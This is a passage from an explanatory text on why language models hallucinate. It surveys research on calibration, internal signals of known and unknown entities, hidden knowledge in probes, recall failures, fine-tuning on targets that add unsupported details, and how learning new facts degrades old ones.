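Reinforcement learning can damage calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) plots the model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice exam against its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem in their tuned models, but a temperature adjustment mostly fixed it on several tests. A temperature of 2.6, for example, turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0.3. This adjustment never changes the ranking of the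 options, so the tuned models must have kept much of the information about which answers were likely to be correct, but with exaggerated confidence.

GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

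### Adding up the wordings

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris in any wording, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. A model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

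Nearly all of the base models passed this test on trivia, harder factual questions and math problems, as long as they answered immediately in a word or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well. Many of the chat models were overconfident. The type of tuning mattered. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one also trained to favor preferred replies over rejected ones.

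Nakkiran and colleagues explain the base models' calibration with an argument similar to the one that pretraining keeps δ small in the lower bound on errors. If a model is overconfident, lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer would reduce the loss, so pretraining should already have made that change. But the model can make the change only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, which answer it will give.

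To test that condition, the researchers trained small add-ons to predict a model's answers to math problems from the question alone. Models that easily learned to make these predictions were also better calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning made calibration on math worse, presumably because a model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. The explanation is still partly conjecture, since the researchers have proved only one of its three steps and have weaker results for the other two.

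A base model's spread of answers is therefore a good guide to how often it is right, but a single answer doesn't show that spread. A user would have to ask for many descriptions of The Lantern to learn that the model's confidence in "cheap" is only 50%, because each description that named a price would state it as fact.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a more direct signal inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

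Some features were active almost exclusively on known subjects and others almost exclusively on unknown ones, and the best of them made this distinction for all four types of subject. One feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine", and another to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and "Turquoise Submarine", a song the Beatles never recorded. The "known" and "unknown" labels are imperfect, since a model can correctly guess two facts about a subject it doesn't know, or miss the few facts it is tested on about a subject it does know.

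The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was about twice as strong as all the activity normally present at that point in the model, so the experiment shows that the feature can change how often the model declines, but not how much it does so in ordinary use.

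The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the familiarity signal exists before chat tuning. Chat tuning seems to have connected that signal to saying that the model lacks the information, which base models seldom do. The connection is incomplete. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown subject, it still leaned toward "yes", and strengthening the features shifted its reply only a little.

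Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks a question, features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model says which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to do so for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

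A model can also recognize a name without being able to recall the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the same model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. Similarly, if The Lantern were famous for its ravioli, its name could suppress a refusal even if the model had to guess the price.

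### Neurons that predict wrong answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons, the basic computing units of a model, whose activity predicts a wrong answer. They asked each model each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible. In all six models, the classifier needed fewer than one neuron in 1,000.

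On new trivia answers, half of them right and half wrong, these classifiers sorted 70% to 84% correctly. Classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons sorted 56% to 68% correctly. Results were less consistent on questions about things that don't exist. The classifier for Llama 3.3 70B was correct 96.7% of the time, while the one for Llama 3.1 8B was correct only 43.1% of the time, worse than its random-neuron classifier. For Mistral 7B, the random-neuron classifier reached 80.9%, so the signal in that model must be spread widely.

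Gao and colleagues also tested the classifiers, unchanged, on the base versions of the six models. The classifiers predicted wrong answers better than chance in every case, and in most models tuning had altered the selected neurons less than other neurons. This suggests that the signal arises in pretraining, though it may predict errors without causing them.

To test for causation, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activity by factors of up to three. The models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's wrong corrections and obey harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply, and that invented answers are one result of it. Only the false-premise test, however, comes close to measuring how often a model invents facts.

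Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. In Gemma, the selected neurons again predicted wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on general web questions. The evidence that these neurons cause wrong answers was much weaker. Switching them off lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing a cause of errors should have raised it. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the selected neurons.

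Cavus and colleagues interpret this small drop as support for a causal role. But they selected every neuron the classifier used, while Gao and colleagues kept only those whose activity pointed toward a wrong answer. Some of the neurons Cavus and colleagues switched off may therefore have been associated with right answers.

The choice of neurons was also partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets of neurons only partly overlapped. A classifier limited to a few neurons will use one from a group of similar neurons and leave out the rest. The signal for wrong answers seems real, but there is little reason to think it is confined to a particular few neurons.

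### From a readable signal to knowledge

A probe is a classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. If a probe can separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, that doesn't show that the model can tell them apart, because the probe may be detecting something else that correlates with being right. Suppose a model gives the right price for 90 of 100 famous restaurants and 40 of 100 obscure ones. A probe that detects only fame could label every answer about a famous restaurant right and every answer about an obscure one wrong. It would be correct for 150 of the 200 answers, or 75%, without using any information about prices.

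A probe can also learn the task from its own training data. Cavus and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and Liang in which probes scored well even on random labels.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, designed a stricter test that compares different answers to the same question, so the fame of the subject can't help. They measure knowledge of a fact as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

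One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Pairing each of two right answers with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of them, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, was 0.375. A probe trained on other questions ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

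Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's output probabilities. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers call this gap hidden knowledge. For 7.2% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts.

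This is much better evidence of knowledge than a probe that only sorts right answers from wrong ones, because recognizing that "BMW" is wrong doesn't require knowing who made the bus. But the probe can rank an answer first without being confident in it, and it gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 46.5%. When the model never produced a right answer, the researchers added it to the list. As the only answer the model hadn't written, it might have stood out for some reason other than being true. The probe also doesn't show that the model uses this information when it writes. Showing that would take an intervention like those of Ferrando and colleagues.

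Selecting the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples used some of the hidden knowledge, raising average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the right answer.

### Missing facts and failed recall

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these causes in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. They count it as known if the model can correctly answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model might name the club where Oasis played its first show, but not the band that played its first show at that club.

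GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, models like these failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. Small models had stored far fewer. The smallest version of Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, and the largest lacked 23%.

The strongest models' main difficulty with rare facts was recalling them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed ones. It could directly recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed ones. Reverse questions followed a similar pattern. GPT-5 did worse on them than on direct questions when it had to write the answer (74% versus 82.9%), but models did no worse on them when they could choose from a list.

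The definitions probably exaggerate recall failures, because a fact counts as stored if the model passes one question, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would fail at least one of the four for 34% of the facts. The Wikipedia text may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to choose facts that are hard to guess. Pretraining corpora cover Wikipedia unusually well, so the 95% figure can't be extended to strangers' birthdays or the price of a meal at The Lantern.

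Reasoning before answering let models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. It is surprising that reasoning helps with questions that need no logical steps. In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two explanations, which they report in *Thinking to Recall*. The first is extra computation. When they replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning.

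The other explanation is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It gave the right name when the prompt included facts about the earlier kings from the model's own reasoning.

Since the model writes these related facts itself, it may invent them. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions probably account for part of this gap, because they lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question and still found an effect. They measured it by the slope of a fitted line, which was 0.84. A slope of 1 would mean no effect. Random variation between attempts would also lower the slope, so the true effect may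 be smaller.

Fine-tuning is better suited to repairing failures of recall than to filling in missing facts. Calderon and colleagues recommend post-training for facts that a model has stored but can't recall, and larger models or more pretraining data for facts it lacks. Suppose the corpus contains a review of The Lantern that mentions its low prices, and the model can complete the review but can't answer a question about those prices. Fine-tuning on questions about other restaurants might help it recall them. But if the corpus never gave The Lantern's prices, that training can't supply them. The developer could add them to the fine-tuning data, which carries risks that a later section covers. Otherwise the model can only guess or abstain.

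## Fine-tuning on examples that say more than their input

The people who write fine-tuning examples often know more than the input contains, and some of that knowledge ends up in their text. The result is divergence, a mismatch in which the target (the output that training makes more likely) includes unsupported details. Here is a made-up pair in the style of the restaurant data:

input: name: The Copper Kettle; food: French; area: city center

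target: "The Copper Kettle is a moderately priced French restaurant in the city center."

The price in the target may well be correct, but the input record doesn't give one, so the model can only fit the target better by becoming more likely to state prices that records leave out.

Suppose that 20% of the targets for records without a price name one anyway. A model that adds a price with a probability of 20% has an average loss of 0.50 on the choice between adding and omitting it. A model that sticks to the record, and adds a price with a probability of only 0.1%, has an average loss of 1.38. If none of the targets added a price, the losses would be 0.22 and 0.001, so training would favor the second model. The formula is the same as in pretraining, and the examples alone determine whether it penalizes the invented price or the missing one. (A target can also contain a fact that the input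 asks for but the model has never learned, which is a matter for the next section.)

### How often targets go beyond their inputs

In many large datasets, the target text includes details missing from the input because nobody wrote it from that input. WikiBio, for example, contains 728,321 fact tables from Wikipedia, each automatically paired with the first sentence of the same article, according to *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021). Whoever wrote that sentence was introducing a person and had no reason to limit it to facts in the table.

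In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019) asked three crowd workers per table-sentence pair whether a reader could infer everything in the sentence from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the sentences contained information that couldn't be inferred from the table. This figure is approximate because the workers' agreement was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They sometimes disagreed about which inferences were reasonable, as readers might about whether an Italian restaurant serves pasta.

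Targets that say more than their input also distort evaluation. In an example from Dhingra and colleagues, a table gives the dates, birthplace and occupation of the drummer Michael Dahlquist, and the target adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm. They wrote three possible outputs and scored them with BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences an output shares with the target. The output that falsely said he played in the Grateful Dead scored highest, at 0.79. One that correctly added his birthplace from the table got 0.73, and one that only called him a drummer got 0.71. A developer who uses such scores to choose between models may therefore pick one that invents more.

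Kang and Hashimoto (2020) found the same problem in news headlines. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, they sorted 300 headlines from a large news dataset by hand, and 35% contained facts missing from the text they summarized. One headline said that Microsoft was making a software upgrade available on Thursday, but the text gave no day. A model that learns to give "Thursday" a high probability there will also add days to other headlines.

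*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (Flores and Cohan, 2024) gives a medical example. Some expert summaries in its data contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that is not in the input. Models fine-tuned on these summaries write the same phrase with wrong dates. They have learned to put a date there, but they cannot get the correct one from the input.

### News summaries with and without pretraining

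The examples might only bring out a habit that the model already had from pretraining. Maynez and colleagues compared summarizers with and without pretraining, using the same 226,711 BBC articles and their one-sentence summaries. Each summary is the sentence that the journalist wrote to introduce the article, so it often contains information that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

Four systems summarized 500 test articles. Three trained annotators read each summary and marked any words the article didn't support. The table counts a summary only if all three marked at least one word the same way. "True despite that" means that a summary had unsupported content, but the annotators confirmed everything in it using Wikipedia and Google.

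| Writer | Pretrained | Any unsupported content | Added material | True despite that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | No | 75.3% | 63.3% | 2.6% |
| TConvS2S | No | 78.5% | 71.5% | 5.4% |
| TranS2S | No | 79.3% | 68.1% | 4.6% |
| BertS2S | Yes | 73.1% | 64.1% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists | – | 76.9% | 73.1% | Not checked |

TranS2S and BertS2S make the best comparison because their designs are nearly the same. TranS2S started training with random parameters, while BertS2S started with those of BERT, the pretrained model that guessed actors' native languages from their names. TranS2S was trained only on BBC articles and their opening sentences, yet it added details about as often as the journalists did. It should have added few if the tendency came mainly from pretraining, so the task data can evidently teach a model to add details without pretraining.

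Pretraining seems to have helped a little, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two systems differ by only four points in added material, and Maynez and colleagues don't list that difference as statistically significant. BERT also learned to fill in blanked-out words rather than to continue a text. Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned an autoregressive GPT model too, but left it out of the human evaluation because its automatic scores were poor. So the experiment provides little evidence about the kind of pretraining behind most current assistants.

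About 11% of BertS2S's summaries with unsupported content were true, compared with 3% to 7% for the other systems. Cao and colleagues found that about half of the entities BART added to summaries of BBC articles were true. But they judged each entity separately, whereas in the 11% figure one false detail makes a whole summary count as false. BART may also have learned more facts than BertS2S.

*FEQA* (2020) found that summarizers trained on stories from CNN and the Daily Mail were significantly more faithful to the source than ones trained on the BBC data. The target summaries for the CNN and Daily Mail stories mostly copy phrases from the article. The result fits the idea that models learn to add details from their target summaries, but copying is also an easier way to be faithful, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributes.

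### The cleaned restaurant data

Dušek and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the model and the task fixed and changing only how far the targets diverged from their inputs. They used the restaurant data, where in up to 40% of the pairs the description omits something in the record or adds something to it. They left the descriptions unchanged and used a script to find the attributes in each one and edit the record to match. If a worker had added a price, the script added it to the record.

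Their main system, TGen, had no pretraining. Training it on the cleaned pairs cut its slot error rate on the original test set from 4.27% to 0.12%, a reduction of 97%. Almost all of that reduction was in omissions, which fell from 4.11% to 0.02%. Additions, the errors that involve invented details, fell only from 0.14% to 0.10%, so the result is only weak evidence that cleaning the data reduces invention.

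The results were better on the cleaned test set, where additions fell from 0.40% to 0.07%, and to 0.05% when the researchers corrected only the added attributes in the training data, not the omissions. But additions rose slightly on both test sets for a second system, SC-LSTM, which did badly on this dataset throughout. The researchers found no additions when they read 100 outputs from each of four versions of TGen.

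The script misses added details like the Tuscan beef, so they remain in the cleaned data and aren't counted as errors. The restaurant results are consistent with the idea that models learn to add details from examples that contain such additions, but the results are based on very few cases.

### Dialogue data and the models trained on it

Research on dialogue has found a larger effect. In the dataset Wizard of Wikipedia, one crowd worker asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers using a short Wikipedia passage. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had two linguists check 200 replies from this dataset and 200 from each of two similar ones, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. They counted a reply as hallucinated if the passage didn't fully support it, even if it was true. The table compares the human replies with those of two models,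 GPT-2 and the BART-based DoHA, fine-tuned on each dataset.

| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% |
| TopicalChat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% |

More than half of the hallucinated human replies in each dataset expressed opinions, feelings or personal experience. One wizard wrote "I absolutely love to surf", which may have been true of that person. A model fine-tuned on such replies will also claim to love surfing, which is an invented detail.

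Dziri and colleagues conclude that both the datasets and the models are to blame, since the models hallucinated more often than the people whose replies they were trained on. With only 200 replies per group, a six-point gap could be chance, but GPT-2's gaps of 15 to 19 points are too large for that. The researchers suggest several causes, including biases from pretraining and over-reliance on the model's own earlier words, but they didn't test them.

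Decoding could explain some of the gap. The models used top-p sampling at 0.6, which favors choices that are already common. If 62% of replies contained an unsupported remark, and including one were a single yes-or-no choice, this setting would discard the less likely option and the model would include a remark every time. Real replies involve many smaller choices, so the effect would be weaker, but it could occur without any bias from pretraining.

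For *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers then edited the wizard's replies in about 5,600 of the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. They changed 84.7% of the replies, removing whatever the passage didn't support and having the wizard admit ignorance where the passage held no answer. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful to the passage.

The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the pretrained model T5 on the original conversations and another on the edited ones. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of the first model's replies and 23.2% of the second's, even though the edited dataset is only about a third as large. The improvement carried over to a different dataset, TopicalChat, where the T5 trained on edited conversations hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for a T5 trained on TopicalChat itself.

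This is the best evidence here that examples teach a model to add details. But only 5.6% of the edited replies contained hallucinations, and the model still hallucinated four times as often as that. Decoding is a poor explanation for the increase this time, because cutting off unlikely options should make rare hallucinations rarer. The additional hallucinations may come from patterns learned in pretraining, or from failures to use the passage correctly.

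### Old facts against new input

Errors can also come from what a model learned in pretraining. Ribeiro, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Pretrained Language Models for Graph-to-Text Generation*, fine-tuned a small T5 to turn lists of facts into sentences and then gave it false facts. When the input put the United States inside California, the model repeated the false claim, but when the input put it inside Amarillo, Texas, the model wrote that Amarillo is part of the United States. That sentence is true, but it is an intrinsic error because it contradicts the input.

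A second version of the model, trained on inputs in random order, corrected both facts. Only the word order shows which place is inside the other, and this model had learned to ignore order. It therefore had to get the direction from somewhere else, which it could usually do. On a dataset of common facts from Wikipedia, shuffling the input lowered the BLEU score only from 63.4 to 61.5, but on sentences with much more specific content, it lowered the score from 36.8 to 15.6.

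Ribeiro and colleagues show only a handful of altered facts, and they can't tell whether the model learned the true versions in pretraining or in fine-tuning. Still, if a well-known cheap restaurant raises its prices and the owner updates the record, a model writing its listing might go on calling it cheap.

### Which comparison isolates which cause

| Comparison | What it isolates | Result |
|---|---|---|
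| Same data, with and without pretraining | The effect of pretraining | 73.1% and 79.3% of summaries with unsupported content (Maynez and colleagues) |
| Same pretrained model, edited and original data | The effect of the examples | 23.2% and 55.8% of replies with hallucinations (Dziri and colleagues) |
| Same model, prompted and fine-tuned | What fine-tuning adds to existing habits | None of these studies ran it |

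The first two results suggest that the task data is the larger cause, at least for models of that period. But they come from different tasks, so the sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. A better experiment would train a pretrained model and one without pretraining on the same task, once with clean targets and once with divergent ones. If the pretrained model added more details than the other after training on clean targets, pretraining would be the likely source.

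A researcher could also test this question by prompting a base model to describe some records, then fine-tuning the same model on divergent pairs and prompting it again. Any prices in the first set of descriptions would have to come from pretraining or the prompt. A chat assistant is less suitable for this test because it has already been fine-tuned on examples that its developer usually hasn't published.

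### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to filter out examples whose targets say more than their inputs. Flores and Cohan removed every BBC example whose target contained a name, date or number missing from the article, which was 46% of the training set. The share of outputs with an unsupported name, date or number fell only from 76.9% to 69.3%. The drop may have been small because they started from a BART model already fine-tuned on the unfiltered BBC data.

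Filtering worked much better on the CNN and Daily Mail data, where targets have several sentences. Deleting only the offending sentences kept 99% of the examples and lowered the rate from 68.1% to 32.0%. With small datasets, filtering may leave too few examples. Removing every divergent pair from a set of 3,568 medical examples left only 245.

Filtering can also make outputs less complete. Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, trained a model on the cleanest fifth of WikiBio. The score for how much relevant information the output includes fell from 42.0 to 37.7, while the matching accuracy score rose only from 75.9 to 76.3.

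Her alternative was to keep every example and label it. Each input gets one of five tags according to how noisy its target is, and at test time the user always supplies the cleanest tag. The simpler of her two noise scores is

noise = 1 − (different target words that also appear in the input / different target words)

The description of The Copper Kettle has 12 different words, six of which are missing from the record, so its score is 0.5. Without "moderately priced", the score would still be 0.4, because words like "is" and "restaurant" also count as noise. The second score avoids this by comparing two models, one given the record and one not. It counts the words that the first model predicts incorrectly and the second gives a higher probability, since the record evidently doesn't explain them.

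Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary model's sentences faithful, compared with 76% when tags from the first score were used and 66% with tags from the second. The ordinary model mentioned an average of 4.5 table entries per sentence, which fell to 4.3 with the first kind of tag and did not change with the second. None of these models was pretrained, so this is another case of a model learning to add details from its training data alone, and the tags let the user turn much of that behavior off.

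Tags can have greater drawbacks in conversation. In the *FaithDial* experiments, tags that steered T5 toward the passage reduced hallucinations from 55.8% to 44.2% with the original training data, but cooperativeness, which raters scored from 1 to 4, fell from 2.97 to 1.97. In the earlier dialogue study, a GPT-2 with similar tags often copied large parts of the passage whether or not they answered the user. Training on the edited conversations without tags improved both measures, raising cooperativeness to 3.63, but workers had to rewrite more than 21,000 replies.

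A third remedy, loss truncation, ignores training examples with a high loss, on the assumption that unsupported facts are hard to predict. In Kang and Hashimoto's headline data, headlines with facts not in the article had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. They first trained a model on all the examples and then skipped the 60% with the highest loss. They also generated many headlines and kept only the most probable tenth. Raters scored these headlines 3.79 for how much of their information came from the article, compared with 3.63 for human headlines.

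The headlines were also less varied, with a diversity score of 0.12, compared with 0.98 for ordinary sampling. Loss truncation without the final selection scored 0.88, but the researchers didn't report the accuracy of those headlines, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the training.

Loss truncation also works poorly on some datasets because examples with unsupported details don't have higher loss than the others. Flores and Cohan found that it lowered the rate of unsupported items only from 76.9% to 72.6% on the BBC data, where examples with and without such items had nearly the same loss. Unsupported names there were, if anything, easier to predict than supported ones. Once a model learns to predict the details that writers routinely add, those details have low loss, so truncation keeps the additions that are easiest to imitate. On a set of simplified medical sentences, by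 contrast, the method cut the rate from 35.7% to 4.6%.

Developers can also select among finished outputs without changing the training. Maynez and colleagues used a separate classifier to pick, from four systems' summaries of each article, the one most likely to follow from the article. This raised the share of faithful summaries from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%, but the selected summaries were somewhat less similar to the journalists' sentences. The weakness of such a classifier is that it would also give a high score to a summary that just copied the article's first sentence.

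### Current models

Users now mostly ask a general assistant to summarize a document or describe data, without fine-tuning it for that task. The rates at which summarizers from 2020 invented details are therefore weak evidence about current models, which differ from them in size, pretraining and later training.

Recent figures for work with supplied documents look much lower, but they measure something else. Roig's figure of about 6% for DeepSeek V3.1, for example, is a rate per question. A summary contains several statements, any of which could be unsupported. If errors were independent, a model that made errors in 6% of statements would make at least one in about 27% of five-statement summaries.

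*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which up to 27% of generated facts contained fabrications. The rate varied widely by type of question and document, and was higher for summaries of complex content and for work across languages. The paper also reports that structural constraints made models more faithful without retraining. If that holds generally, current models can often stay within a source when the task requires it, and a user who wants an accurate listing for The Lantern should ask the model to leave out anything the record doesn't give.

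## How learning new facts damages old ones

A developer who wants a model to know what meals cost at The Lantern could fine-tune it on questions and answers about restaurant prices. Even if every answer were true and included only what its question asked for, the model might afterwards give wrong prices for restaurants it used to get right.

Several researchers, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, had conjectured that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this idea, that such training makes a model worse at questions it could already answer. To do this, they first had to find out what the model knew.

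### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The method, called SliCK, tests a base model on each question 170 times. It uses ten prompts, each with four similar questions and their answers as examples. For each prompt, it collects one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the four resulting categories and each one's share of the questions.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share | Example |
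|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda, but sometimes the model said Belmopan) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist, but the greedy answers included actor) |
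| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County, but the model named various US states) |

Knowledge in the lower categories is hard to distinguish from guessing. A model that knows nothing about Scott McGrew might well say "journalist" at least once in 160 samples, because it is a common occupation. The Unknown category seems more reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, the model answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. SliCK counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected text exactly, but a manual check of 100 answers marked wrong found that 90 were in fact wrong.

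### Slow learning followed by damage

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's base model PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions of 12 kinds, such as where someone was born or which music label represents an artist. They varied the share of Unknown questions from 0 to 100% and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training set). The test questions were about different people and places, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

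The model learned examples with facts it didn't know much more slowly than examples with facts it knew. When half of the training examples were unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%. By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at the peak, but it clearly improved accuracy after 50 epochs. Unknown examples therefore seem to do little harm until the model learns them. A simple formula fitted the results from all the training sets well:

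test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)

If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of that half should cause a fall of about 4 percentage points (8.3 × 0.5), which is close to the observed fall of 4.2 points.

The overall figures understate the damage to secure knowledge, because the test also includes many questions the model could never answer. In training on only Unknown examples, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

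The damage also spread to seven kinds of question that were not in the training data, although the largest drop was about 6 points, compared with 14 for the trained kinds. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

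Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or by removing unknown examples. The choice of known examples also matters. Training only on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls unreliably, gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for training only on HighlyKnown facts. Most of the gain came on MaybeKnown test questions, so practice on these facts may help the model recall others like them.

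These experiments used one model and short answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy on longer text with two newer models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The most effective method rewrote the target answers to keep only claims the base model could consistently recall. It reduced factual errors while largely preserving the models' general abilities. However, the paper's measure covers false claims of every kind, so it doesn't show how many of those claims were about facts the models had once known.

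### Overconfidence about people the model has never seen

Nobody knows exactly which facts were in the pretraining data of a model like PaLM 2-S. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on invented biographies. The default model had 44 million parameters and was trained on biographies of 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer.

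The researchers compared the model's loss with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of a model that has learned how common each answer is but nothing about any individual. If there are 50 equally common college majors, for example, giving each a probability of 2% produces a loss of 3.91. If a model instead picks one major at random, gives it 90% and splits the rest evenly, its average loss is 6.07. A loss above the baseline therefore suggests unjustified confidence.

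The model's loss on people it had never seen in training rose above the baseline at about the time it began to learn facts about individuals. Its confidence in its answers about these unseen people grew over the same period. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so its probabilities contained some information about which answers were guesses.

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred training steps, it had lost much of its accuracy on the original people and learned very little about the new ones. Accuracy on the original people fell further when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the training data reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial drop.

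The damage came from fine-tuning on people who were entirely new to the model, not from further training itself. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in pretraining, there was no sudden loss of old facts, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

Zucchet and colleagues looked for the damage in the two main parts of each layer of the model. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from a person's name to the place where the model has to write an employer. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, and earlier research suggests that it works somewhat like a store of facts. Attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. A tiny network with no attention, trained to match random inputs to answers, also lost its old pairs when it learned new ones. The researchers therefore concluded that new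 entries in the feed-forward store corrupt old ones.

### Separating the task from the facts

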